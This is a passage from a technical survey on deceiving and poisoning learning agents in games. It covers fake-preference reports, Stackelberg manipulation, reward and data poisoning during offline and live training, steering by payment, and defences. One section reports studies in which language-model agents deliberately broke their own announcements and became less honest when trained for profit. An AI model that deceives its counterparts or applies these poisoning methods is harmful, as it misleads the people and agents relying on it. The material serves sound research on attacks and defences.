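Checking the base policies is enough, because the victim's payoff against a mixture of them is an average of its payoffs against each one. Let z* be the largest possible z, and let X be the set of all policies that earn at least z* against each base policy.

The attacker's problem is harder because it contains a minimisation over X inside a maximisation over y. Duality, a standard method for turning one linear program into another with the same value, replaces the inner minimisation with a maximisation. The attacker chooses its action probabilities y, weights wₖ ≥ 0 and a number α to maximise

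z* Σ wₖ − α,

subject to u₂(i, y) + α ≥ Σ wₖ u₁(i, yₖ) for every victim action i.

Any solution guarantees the attacker a payoff of at least z* Σ wₖ − α against every policy x in X, because averaging the constraints over x gives u₂(x, y) ≥ Σ wₖ u₁(x, yₖ) − α ≥ z* Σ wₖ − α. By duality, the best such guarantee equals the attacker's worst-case payoff. For the secure victim in the example, z* is ½ and the base policies are Left and Right. If the attacker plays Left, sets α and the weight on Left to 0, and sets the weight on Right to 5, both constraints hold and the guarantee is ½ × 5 = 2.5.

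In a Markov game, the attacker uses backward induction and solves the two programs in every state. This takes polynomial time if K grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of attacker actions. The method requires a belief set that lets the attacker mix the base policies differently in each state. It also requires the victim to play well from every state, including states the victim thought it would never reach, because an attacker who departs from its reported preferences may take the game there.

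### Choosing the lie

An attacker could present infinitely many false reward functions. McMahan and colleagues restrict the attacker to those that make one of its policies strictly dominant in every state, and assume that the victim then expects the attacker to follow that policy. The victim's behaviour depends only on which policy appears dominant, so the attacker can choose a fake policy first, then construct rewards that make it dominant. Only a deterministic policy can be strictly dominant, which leaves finitely many candidates.

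The rewards are easy to invent. McMahan and colleagues give the attacker a bonus for each action that agrees with the fake policy, with larger bonuses at earlier steps. A flat bonus would also work, because following the fake policy would then earn the same later reward from every state, and deviating at any step could only lose that step's bonus.

In a one-step game, the attacker can find the best lie of this kind in polynomial time by trying each of its actions as the fake dominant action and solving the second linear program for each. McMahan and colleagues claim the same for Markov games, where their algorithm works backwards and chooses the fake action that gives the attacker the highest value in each state.

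That claim is false for games with two or more steps. Suppose the victim first decides whether to stay out, which earns it 1.5 and the attacker 0, or to enter this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 5 | 2, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the victim expects Left, it plays Down and the attacker earns 6. If it expects Right, it plays Up, and the attacker plays Left and earns 5. The algorithm therefore fakes Left. But a victim who expects Left expects only 1 from entering, so it stays out and the attacker earns 0. If the attacker had faked Right, the victim would have expected 2 and entered, and the attacker would have earned 5. The algorithm fails because a lie about a later step also changes how much the victim expects to gain from reaching that step. The attacker can still use backward induction to evaluate any one lie, but the number of deterministic policies to try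 grows exponentially with the number of states and steps.

Even in one step, the best lie may not involve a strictly dominant action. In the following game, the victim has a safe middle action:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

The attacker wants the victim to play Middle. The victim plays Top if it is sure the attacker will play Left, and Bottom if it is sure the attacker will play Right. The attacker therefore earns 1 whether it tells the truth or fakes a preference for Right. But if the attacker claims to be indifferent between Left and Right, the victim must allow for both and plays Middle, and the attacker earns 6. McMahan and colleagues mention an extension that covers several equally good fake actions, but with m actions there are 2^m − 1 sets to try.

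McMahan and colleagues present no experiments, so their paper does not show how often real learning agents would accept such a report or how much they would lose.

### Belief sets from coarse correlated equilibria

Suppose the victim's belief set contains the attacker's marginal policy from every CCE of the reported game. In the first example, this leaves the belief set unchanged. Each player has two actions, so every CCE is a CE. An attacker told to play Right would switch to Left if there were any chance of the victim playing Up, so no CE pairs Up with Right. Up could then be paired only with Left, against which Down is better, so the victim never plays Up. It is willing to play Down as long as the attacker plays Left at least half the time, so the belief set still contains exactly the policies that play Left at least that often.

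In other games the CCE belief set is larger, and this can make the victim more cautious. In the following game from the previous section, both players receive the same payoff:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play A. But using a fair coin toss to choose between (A, A) and (C, C) is a CCE, since each player earns 2 by following the coin and at most 2 from any fixed action. The victim must therefore allow for an attacker who plays A and C half the time each. Against this attacker, the victim earns 1.5 from A and 2 from B.

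B guarantees the victim at least 2 against the whole belief set. The attacker would gain at least 1 by replacing C with B and lose at most 1 by replacing A with B. If it played C more often than A, it would therefore profit by switching to always playing B. So in every CCE the attacker plays A at least as often as C, which gives the victim at least 2 from B.

A victim with CCE beliefs plays B because no other policy guarantees it as much, even though repeated elimination of dominated actions would have ruled B out. The attacker's best reply is A, and both earn 3. If the attacker falsely claimed that A was its strictly dominant action, the victim would play A and both would earn 4.

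In a one-step game, the belief set is a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The CCE conditions are finitely many linear inequalities on the probabilities σ(a), so the CCEs form a convex polytope. Taking the marginal only adds up probabilities, which is a linear operation, so the attacker's marginals form a polytope too. This set therefore consists of all mixtures of finitely many corner policies, as McMahan and colleagues assume.

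But the number of corners may be too large for their running-time guarantee. Suppose that in a zero-sum game, an attacker hides in one of 2k places, arranged in k pairs. The victim searches one pair and wins 1 if the attacker is there and 0 otherwise. The attacker's marginal policies in CCEs are its maximin policies, under which it hides in each pair with probability 1/k. It can split that probability between the pair's two places in any way. A corner policy puts all of each pair's probability on one place, so there are 2^k corners, which is more than a million with 40 places.

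For 40 places, 800 probabilities and 60 no-deviation conditions completely define the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs), so the attacker does not have to list its corners. Applying duality to those conditions gives linear programs of moderate size for both players. The running-time condition in the paper therefore fails, but the one-step problem remains easy. Nash belief sets generally have no comparably short description, since even finding one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

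Markov games are less convenient because the equilibrium chosen for a later step can determine which behaviours are equilibria at an earlier one, as when the prisoner's dilemma is followed by chicken. The belief set then links the attacker's behaviour across steps, but McMahan and colleagues' algorithm requires a set in which the attacker can mix independently in each state. Adding every combination of these behaviours to the set would restore independence but make the victim more pessimistic.

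In a one-step game, a lie with a strictly dominant policy works exactly as it did under Nash beliefs. A player with a strictly dominant action always plays it in a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), so the belief set contains only the fake action. The same holds in a Markov game if the CCE condition applies to each one-step game.

The attack also works if the victim assumes only an approximate equilibrium. If the fake action appears better by a margin of at least ι, an ε-approximate CCE gives the attacker's other actions a total probability of at most ε/ι. In the first example, the victim keeps playing Up as long as every belief in its set gives Left a probability below ½, so the attacker only has to claim that it prefers Right by more than 2ε. For the same reason, a victim who only partly trusts the report is not protected unless its belief set includes a probability of at least ½ for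 Left.

### What the attack still assumes

The most important assumption is that the victim believes the report. McMahan and colleagues also assume that the belief set is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. The attack only requires the attacker to know the belief set. Assuming common knowledge also makes the victim's trust harder to explain, because a victim who knows that its opponent can predict its behaviour has a reason to ask who spread the report.

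The attacker must know the victim's true payoffs, and both players must know the game's dynamics. If the victim had a different model of how actions change the state, the attacker would need to know that model to predict the victim's response.

In a Markov game, the attack also depends on the victim continuing to believe the report after seeing evidence against it. The attacker may reveal the lie at the first step by playing an action that the report ruled out. The victim in McMahan and colleagues' model keeps believing the report anyway, but a real victim could switch to a maximin policy as soon as it saw such an action.

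A lie cannot help the attacker if the victim has a strictly dominant action, because the victim plays that action whatever it believes. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) makes the same point about deception over many rounds, and shows that in other games the gain from deception can be arbitrarily large.

Some models drop the assumption that the attacker knows what the victim believes. Hypergame theory, the subject of *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025), is a general framework for players who perceive different games. In one such model, from *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024), each player follows a Nash equilibrium of the game it perceives and ignores what the others perceive. In the first example, the victim would then play Up after the false report, while the attacker would expect Down and play Left at least half the time. The attacker would earn between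 2.5 and 5, so knowing that the victim believed the lie would raise its payoff by up to 2.5. Computing the outcome of this model, called the misinformed equilibrium, is PPAD-complete because it requires finding a Nash equilibrium of each perceived game. Inception avoids this difficulty by faking a dominant strategy.

*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) gives another example of a player who lies and then acts on its true preferences. Two agents collect data at a cost of 1 per unit, and a mechanism recommends how much each should collect. The first agent earns 100 if it ends up with at least ten units, and the second earns 20 if it ends up with at least eight. If both report honestly, the mechanism recommends six and four units, and the first agent's net payoff is 94. If the first agent claims to have no use for data, the mechanism recommends that the second collect all eight units it needs.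 The first agent then collects five and obtains the rest through the exchange, for a net payoff of 95. The second agent's net payoff falls by 4 because it collects four more units than it would have if the first had been honest.

### Victims who doubt the report

Several equilibrium concepts describe players who know that they lack information. To compare them, suppose that a fraction p of the attackers in the first example really prefer Right, while the rest have the payoffs in the table and prefer Left. The victim knows p but cannot tell the two kinds of attacker apart.

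In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, players share a prior probability for each possible set of payoffs, and each maximises its average payoff given what it knows. An attacker who prefers Left gains from being mistaken for one who prefers Right, so it would copy any report that makes the victim play Up. If p is below ½, the victim therefore discounts the report and plays Down, and this attacker earns 0. If p is above ½, the victim plays Up even without a report, and this attacker earns 5.

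A robust-optimisation equilibrium needs no prior. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed it in 2006 for players who know which payoffs are possible and prepare for the worst of them. In the example, the victim prepares for both kinds of attacker by mixing evenly, so an attacker who prefers Left earns 2.5.

Bayes correlated equilibrium keeps the shared prior but makes no assumption about what players learn beyond their initial information. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, define it as a joint distribution over payoffs, private information and actions in which each player's action is optimal given its initial information and the action itself. Bergemann and Morris prove that these distributions are exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium when players may receive extra information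 of any kind.

The damage from selective information has an upper limit. A victim is willing to play Up only if it then meets Right at least as often as Left. Attackers who prefer Left never play Right when the victim might play Up, so the victim can play Up against Right in at most a fraction p of all games, and therefore against Left in at most a fraction p as well. If p is below ½, attackers who prefer Left face Up in at most p/(1 − p) of their games and earn at most 5p/(1 − p) on average.

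If p is 0.2, this limit is 1.25. A reputation service could produce that outcome by giving the label "prefers Right" to every attacker who prefers Right and to a quarter of those who do not. Half the attackers with the label would then prefer Right, which is just enough for the victim to play Up.

| How the victim treats the report when p is 0.2 | What an attacker who prefers Left earns |
|---|---|
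| **Believes it** | 5 |
| **Prepares for both kinds (robust optimisation)** | 2.5 |
| **Uses the prior and discounts it (Bayes–Nash)** | 0 |
| **Uses the prior and any extra information (Bayes correlated)** | 0 to 1.25 |

*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2016), also by Bergemann and Morris, applies this reasoning to a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. Suppose a depositor gains 0.9 by staying with a solvent bank, loses 1 by staying with an insolvent one, and gets 0 by leaving. With no further information, the depositor leaves. A regulator can reduce the probability of leaving to 5% by committing to warn the depositor in one tenth of the cases where the bank is insolvent and to reassure the depositor in all other cases. A reassured depositor is willing to stay because staying then has the same expected payoff as leaving.

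The depositor's own information weakens the regulator's influence. If the depositor also sees an independent signal that is right 82.5% of the time, they leave an insolvent bank at least 67% of the time, rather than 10%, even if the regulator knows what the signal was.

A Bayesian opponent can still be deceived over several steps. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) studies a defender who has private information about the game and an intruder who updates its beliefs by watching where the defender sends resources. In one simulated case, the defender randomises so that the intruder reaches a fork believing the two possibilities are 53% and 47% likely, which leaves it indifferent between the routes. The deception works even though the intruder reasons correctly throughout, because the defender controls how much it can learn.

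These concepts all require the victim to know something true about the range of possible opponents. McMahan and colleagues reject Bayes–Nash and robust-optimisation equilibrium because the victim they study knows nothing definite about the attacker's true rewards. The limit from Bayes correlated equilibrium fails in the same situation. If the attacker can also convince the victim that most attackers prefer Right, it earns 5 again.

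### Lies that the attacker must live up to

If the victim can watch the attacker's behaviour, the attacker may have to act as though its false preferences were real. Researchers have studied this case mainly in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. Birmpas and colleagues proved that a follower who knows both players' payoffs can compute its best false payoffs in polynomial time. The follower can also make the resulting equilibrium unique while losing only an arbitrarily small amount of payoff.

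The main result of *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) is that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, and no others. The follower does this by responding in the way that hurts the leader most unless the leader plays the intended policy.

Suppose the victim in the first example is the leader. With honest information, it commits to Down and earns 1, while the attacker earns 0. The victim's maximin value is ½. When the attacker plays Left, the victim earns the probability with which it plays Down, so the attacker cannot push that probability below ½. The attacker's best result is therefore 2.5, half of what it earned when it could act inconsistently with its lie. When the attacker must act consistently with its lie, the victim is guaranteed its maximin value but loses the benefit of moving first.

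Chen and colleagues remove the assumption that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. The follower submits different false payoffs and sees how the leader responds. For example, it can find the leader's best response to an action by reporting payoffs that make that action strictly dominant. They prove that a polynomial number of such queries is enough to find the best lie. The result requires the leader to treat each report as coming from a new follower, which is plausible on a website where one person can open many accounts. When a game has several equilibria, the follower must also be able to ask about a particular one.

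*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) shows that a leader who anticipates the follower's lie can reduce its loss with a carefully designed policy. However, finding the best such policy is NP-hard, and Chen and colleagues report that even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard.

*Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) finds the follower's best lie in games where players take turns and see every earlier move. If both players in such a game can announce false payoffs, it is an equilibrium for the leader to tell the truth and the follower to lie. In *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider* (2026), the leader lies instead, choosing a false parameter on which two followers base their decisions.

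The attacker may not need to announce anything. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2024) considers players who find their best actions by making small test changes and measuring the effect on their payoffs. A player who knows the pattern of another's tests can time its own actions to distort those measurements. The deceived players then settle at the equilibrium of a different game from the one they are playing. Users can also misreport their preferences to their own learning agents, as in the auctions Kolumbus and Nisan studied.

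Lies need not deceive anyone if everyone expects them. In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider players who each report a number and want the average of the reports to be close to their own true value. They prove that in every equilibrium without randomisation, all but at most one player exaggerate as far as the rules allow. For example, if reports must lie between 0 and 1 and the true values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the players report 0, 0.5 and 1.

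### Do language-model agents believe such lies?

Inception needs a victim who takes reports at face value, and some language-model agents are similarly trusting. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie*, some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, and the trusting models earned less. The gap appeared in the first round and did not close over ten rounds. The lies were mostly deliberate. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of broken announcements contradicted the private plan the model had already written.

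Bargaining experiments suggest that lying about preferences does not automatically benefit the liar. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over everyday goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a reservation price, the worst price it would accept, and in some trials only one side knew both prices. Five models played 80 trials in each condition.

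Another language model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), and the scores averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed side was mildly credulous, averaging between 2.2 and 2.7 on a scale where 2 is neutral. Yet the uninformed side did better. The buyer captured 58% to 70% of the available gains when only the seller knew both prices, and the seller captured 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed side tended to concede towards its opponent's ambitious opening offers.

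The experiment did not compare honest with dishonest informed agents, so the lies may still have helped somewhat. But these agents used their information poorly, whereas McMahan and colleagues' attacker predicts the victim's response exactly and plays the best reply to it. Training could bring such agents closer to that attacker. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to maximise their bargaining profits, the models struck better deals and became less honest.

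## Which equilibria must a poisoning attack remove?

An attacker who can tamper with training can alter the rewards or actions from which the victims learn, so it does not need them to believe a false report. Its usual goal is to make them learn a target policy, and it succeeds reliably only if their algorithms could not settle on any other. If the victims always find a Nash equilibrium, the target must be the only one. Victims with low external regret may settle on any coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), and in finite time they reach only an approximate one. The attacker must then remove every approximate CCE that is far from the target, so it has more equilibria to remove when the victims' solution concept is looser.

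### The price of a unique equilibrium

In the matching game, two players each choose action a or b, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker wants both to play a. Both playing a is already a Nash equilibrium, but so is both playing b.

The most direct attack makes a strictly dominant for both players by a margin ι, between 0 and 1. Action a already beats b by 1 when the opponent plays a, but loses by 1 when the opponent plays b. In the second case, the attacker must raise a's payoff relative to b's by 1 + ι for each player, for a total change in payoffs of 2(1 + ι).

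Changing only the row player's payoffs costs half as much:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | ι, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Action a is now strictly dominant for the row player, who therefore takes it in every CCE. The column player's only best response to a is also a, so both playing a is the only Nash equilibrium and the only CCE. This attack costs 1 + ι. An attack that cost 1 or less would fail even against victims who seek a Nash equilibrium, because neither player would gain by deviating from both playing b, which would therefore remain an equilibrium.

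The larger attack gives the attacker tighter control while the victims are still learning. If ι is 0.1, a 0.01-approximate CCE can miss the target up to 21% of the time after the smaller attack and up to 10% after the larger one. Control is weaker under the smaller attack because the column player has less reason to play a while the row player still sometimes plays b.

With more players, the attacker can apply the same trick in sequence. It makes the target action dominant for the first player, then makes it best for each later player whenever all earlier players follow the target. With ten players who have two actions each, full dominance requires the target action to win 5,120 comparisons, one for each player and each combination of the others' actions. The sequential method requires only 1,023 of these.

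Han and colleagues also point out that a target can be the only equilibrium without being dominant for everyone. Their attacker may use only payoffs from a fixed list, such as win, lose and tie, because unusual values would be easy to detect. Making a target strictly dominant takes at least two different values, and making it a strict equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game takes at least three. Their algorithm for general games tries each allowed value for the target action and moves the alternatives to the nearest allowed values below it. This finds the smallest change to the payoffs that makes the target dominant for everyone, but a smaller change may make it the only equilibrium. In the matching game with payoffs restricted to 0 and 1, the algorithm would make a change of size 4 where 2 is enough.

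### When the only Nash equilibrium is not enough

In the matching game, removing the other Nash equilibria also removes the other CCEs. This can fail with three actions, as in this game from earlier sections, in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both playing A is the only Nash equilibrium, so an attacker with this target would not need to attack if the victims were sure to find it. But suppose a mediator chooses (A, B), (B, A) and (C, C) with probability ⅓ each. Each player earns 2 by obeying, 2 by always playing A or always playing B, and 0 by always playing C. This is therefore a CCE, even though the players never both play A.

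An attacker who changes the payoffs by less than 0.5 in total cannot solve the problem. The distribution that plays (A, A) with probability ⅔ and (C, C) with probability ⅓ earns each player 8/3, and no fixed action earns more than 7/3. Each changed payoff affects this comparison with a weight of at most ⅔, so changes totaling less than 0.5 cannot close the gap of ⅓. Raising the row player's payoff for A against C from −1 to 1 + ι, a change of 2 + ι, solves the problem by making A strictly dominant for that player.

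The attacker needs this protection only if it does not know the victims' algorithm. Two Hedge learners, for example, would drop C, which is strictly dominated, and then B, so they would reach the target without any tampering.

Liu and Lai state the attacker's aim as keeping every approximate CCE close to the target. Their formal condition is weaker, requiring only that the target be the sole Nash equilibrium and that no approximate CCE exist that never plays the target in any state. An approximate CCE that occasionally plays the target could therefore satisfy the condition. Their attacks avoid this problem by giving each agent a strict incentive to choose its target action.

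A strict equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone does worse, may not be enough either, because a game can have more than one. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, design rewards that make a chosen behaviour strict under several solution concepts, including CCE. In the original matching game, both playing a is already strict, but so is both playing b.

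### Poisoning recorded data

When agents learn from a stored dataset, the attacker tries to keep its total change to the rewards small. If a combination of actions appears N times in the dataset, raising its average reward by x requires a total change of Nx. The attacker must also allow for the victims' uncertainty, because a cautious learner considers a range of games that fit the data.

Wu and colleagues make the target strictly dominant in every game within that range. If the victims' confidence interval extends ρ on either side of each average reward, the lowest plausible reward for the target action must exceed the highest for any alternative by at least ι. The target's average reward must therefore be higher by at least 2ρ + ι. In a Markov game, the attacker must also bound the value of later steps by working backwards from the last one, but the problem is still a linear program.

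The attack requires every combination of actions to appear in the data in every state and at every step. If one is missing, some learners could assume a reward for it that defeats the attack. If rewards lie between −b and b, the attack is possible whenever ι is at most 2b − (H + 1)ρ, where H is the number of steps. For example, suppose b is 1 and ι is 0.1 in a game with five steps, ten states and four joint actions. With the standard 95% confidence intervals that Wu and colleagues use, 331 appearances of each combination are enough. More data make this condition easier to meet because the victims become more certain, but they also give the attacker more records to edit.

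Attacking each agent separately can waste effort. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, two players have these rewards:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Second** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first action is already dominant for both players. But a player who ignored the other's actions would see rewards of 3 and 1 for the first action, and 2 and 0 for the second. If the 1s and 2s were the most common, the second action would look better, and an attacker who treated the players separately would alter the data unnecessarily to correct this.

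Wu and colleagues construct datasets for which the attack cost of establishing dominance grows at least in proportion to nAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of players and A is the number of actions each has. They attribute this to assuming so little about the victims.

*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) makes stronger assumptions about the victims, who play a two-player zero-sum game and compute a Nash equilibrium in every state. The attacker only has to make the target a strict equilibrium, which involves the action combinations where at least one player follows the target. As the first section explained, a strict pure equilibrium of such a game is also its only CCE, so the attacker does not need to change the data more if the victims look for CCEs instead.

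Suppose the attacker wants both players in rock-paper-scissors to choose rock, and the data contain one record of each of the five combinations that include rock. With a margin of 0.01, the attacker changes the row player's reward from −1 to 0.01 for rock against paper, and from 1 to −0.01 for paper against rock. These changes total 2.02. The dominance attack is impossible here because the data lack the other four combinations. If the data had one record of each of the nine combinations, the dominance attack would require changes totaling at least 4.02.

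The paper also reports an attack cost of 99 for faking a Nash equilibrium and 198 for faking dominance in a noisy version of matching pennies with 100 records for each combination of actions. The difference seems to come from how the two costs are calculated. The row player earns ½ on average when the coins match and −½ when they differ. Raising its reward for heads against tails from −½ to just above ½ makes the target a strict equilibrium and also makes heads strictly dominant for both players. The Nash attack's cost includes this change only once because the column player's reward is always the negative of the row player's. Counting both players' rewards, as the dominance attack's cost does, would double it.

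An attacker cannot reliably fake a mixed equilibrium when the victims' estimates are uncertain, because tiny changes in the rewards shift the equilibrium probabilities. An attacker who controls the rewards exactly can target a mixed equilibrium. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues look for the smallest change to a zero-sum game that produces a chosen equilibrium, which may be mixed, with a value in a chosen range. But a mixed target can be the only Nash equilibrium without being the only CCE. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each of the three ties with equal probability is also a CCE.

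### Tampering during training

An analysis of attacks during live training may count only changes to the rewards that the agents actually receive. By that measure, an attacker can make the target dominant with little change in the long run, because it can leave the target's rewards alone and alter only those that the victims will soon stop encountering.

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) developed this idea for repeated one-step games. In its prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner loses 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner loses 1 and the other loses 5. The attacker wants both to stay silent, so it raises the lone confessor's loss to 2.5 and lowers the silent prisoner's loss to 1.5. Each prisoner then loses at least 0.5 less by staying silent, whatever the other does.

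Each confession therefore adds at least 0.5 to a prisoner's regret. If a prisoner's total regret grows like √T over T rounds, so does the number of times it confesses. The attacker incurs a cost only in those rounds. In simulations, both prisoners stayed silent in 85% of rounds over a run of 10,000 and in 99% over a run of 10 million. The attacker's average cost per round fell from 0.71 in the shorter run to 0.03 in the longer one.

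This approach fails if the target already gives a player the worst possible result, since the attacker cannot make the alternatives look any worse. Ma and colleagues therefore change the game over time. They start with a better result for the target and a clear margin over the alternatives, then move gradually towards a game in which every combination gives the target's original result. The margin shrinks slowly enough for the learners to keep choosing the target. The cost and the number of missed rounds grow like T^(3/4) instead of √T. In a test on rock-paper-scissors, the target was for the row player to lose every round by playing rock against paper. The players chose these moves in 88% of 10 million rounds, at an average cost of 0.40 per round. A version that used only ordinary wins and losses, chosen at random to give the right averages, did almost as well.

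In a Markov game, an agent's action also affects which state comes next, so an attacker who changes only rewards can fail. Liu and Lai define an attack's cost as the number of actions it replaces plus the total size of its reward changes. They define its loss as the number of times an agent chooses something other than its target action. They call an attack efficient and successful if its cost and loss both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

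One of their examples has two steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a target of defecting everywhere. If both agents defect at the first step, each receives 0.2. They then move with probability 0.9 to a state where defecting gives a reward of 0.1, and with probability 0.1 to one where it gives 0.9. If either agent cooperates at the first step, these probabilities are swapped. Following the target gives an expected total reward of 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38. An agent that cooperates at the first step expects 0.82 from the second step alone, so reducing its first reward to 0 is not enough to deter it. The attacker would have to keep changing the rewards for following the target, at a cost that grows in proportion to the length of training.

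An attack that changes only actions can fail even in a one-step game. Suppose both agents receive 1 if they both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect, and the attacker again wants both to defect. Whatever actions the attacker substitutes when an agent cooperates, both agents still receive at least 0.1, so cooperating never looks worse than the target. Both impossibility results apply to attacks that depend only on the current state, step and actions.

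An attacker can sometimes succeed by changing only actions or only rewards. Changing only actions can work if every state has some combination of actions that is worse for all the agents than the target combination. With two agents, the attacker changes nothing when both choose their target actions. If only one does, the attacker replaces their actions with the target combination with probability ¾ and with the bad combination with probability ¼. If neither does, each has probability ½. An agent can therefore make the bad combination less likely by choosing its target action, whatever the other agent does. Changing only rewards works if the attacker can cut the reward for a deviation by more than the agent could later gain from deviating.

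Combining the methods removes the need for these conditions. When an agent chooses anything other than its target action, the attacker sends the target action to the environment instead and gives the agent a reward of 0. The environment then always changes state as though everyone had followed the target, so no agent can reach a better state by deviating. The only requirement is that the target gives every agent a reward of at least some positive amount r in every state and at every step.

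Each deviation adds at least r to an agent's regret and at most 2 to the attack cost, 1 for changing the action and up to 1 for changing the reward. If each of m agents has a total regret of at most R, the loss is at most mR/r and the attack cost is at most 2mR/r. For two agents with a regret of 1,000 each over a million steps and r equal to 0.5, the agents deviate at most 4,000 times and the attack cost is at most 8,000. The attacker doesn't need to know the environment or the learning algorithm.

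The theorem assumes that the agents' algorithms would achieve low regret in any Markov game, which no computationally efficient algorithm does in general. Liu and Lai also analyse V-learning directly, in the harder case where the attacker must discover its best target policy. The attacker first explores, overriding every action and giving every agent a reward of 1 so that the agents learn nothing useful. It then switches to the combined attack. If exploration lasts K^(2/3) of the K episodes (for example, 10,000 of a million), the attack cost and the attacker's lost reward both grow like K^(2/3).

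The experiments with V-learning agree with the theory. Over 10 million episodes of the two-step game, the cost and loss of the combined attack grew more slowly than the number of steps, while those of the single-method attacks grew in proportion to it. All three attacks worked when the target was to cooperate in every state except the one where defecting gives a reward of 0.9. With three simulated recycling robots, the attacker that had to explore did nearly as well as one given its target policy.

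### Steering by payment

A well-meaning designer can use the same methods to move learners to a better outcome. In the matching game, it could promise the row player 1 + ι for playing a whenever the column player plays b. Action a would then be dominant for the row player, and once both players had learned to play a, the designer would pay nothing. Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022), in *Game Implementation*, study how hard it is to compute such promises. They require every undominated strategy to be a desired one, so the column player would need a promise as well.

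Promises are less powerful than poisoning because they can only add to payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. A designer who wants both players to cooperate must pay each of them more than 2 in every round. An attacker who can reduce the reward for defecting needs to change almost no rewards once defection becomes rare.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) removes the assumption that the designer knows the players' payoffs. The designer first learns them by offering payments and watching how no-regret players respond, then steers the players with private signals and further payments. The paper builds on a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that steering in general requires correlated signals and payments that depend on everyone's actions. In the matching game, for example, if the promised payment depended only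 on the row player's action, the designer would have to pay every time that player chose a.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) extends this approach to players with private information. Its algorithm learns the game, computes recommendations that are close to an equilibrium and pays players to follow them. Over time, both the average payment and the rate of disobedience approach zero. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) studies a related setting where the designer also controls what players learn about a hidden state. It finds that if payments shrink toward zero, a set of equilibria may remain and the players could settle on any of them, so guaranteeing one particular outcome in every game requires payments that continue at a constant rate.

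CCEs also have an advantage for designers. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) trains neural networks to design games, using a method that needs the equilibria to form a convex polytope. The CEs and CCEs of a one-step game always do, but its Nash equilibria may not.

### Defences

A learner can have low regret even while under this kind of attack. In Ma and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who always stays silent has no regret under the altered losses. Under the true losses, the prisoner loses 1 more per round than by confessing, as long as the other prisoner stays silent. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) therefore considers both measures of regret for learners whose observed payoffs may be corrupted. It measures corruption across all of a player's actions, including those not taken. By this measure, the attack changes the loss for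 confessing by 1.5 in every round, even when nobody confesses and the attacker therefore changes no loss that a prisoner actually receives.

More exploration can help if the attacker's budget is limited. While the other prisoner stays silent, the attacker must add at least 1 to the loss from each confession to stop confessing from looking better on average. An attacker who can add at most C in total can therefore hide the advantage of confessing for at most C trials. A learner that tried every action more than C times would discover this advantage, but it would lose more in games without an attacker.

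The victim may also be able to reason backwards from the altered rewards. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a single agent whose attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead by a given margin. The agent can work out which original rewards are consistent with such an attack, then choose the policy with the best worst-case result across them. In the poisoned rock-paper-scissors data, two rewards of exactly 0.01 and −0.01 would be suspicious. An attacker who expected this defence could use a larger or less regular margin, but would have to change the rewards more.

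For several agents learning from stored data, the robust method for corrupted preferences described earlier limits the damage when only a small fraction of the records is corrupt, but the attacks on stored rewards may edit every record. Han and colleagues suggest that defenders check diligently for even small changes to the payoffs, which in effect makes tampering harder. If the difficulty outweighed the value of the target, the attacker's best choice would be to leave the game alone.

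## What can an attacker gain from a learner that only minimises regret?

An attacker can steer a learner without tampering with its rewards, by choosing actions for their effect on what the learner does later. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) can mispredict the result because it describes joint play when every player has low regret, and a strategic attacker may accept high regret to influence the learner.

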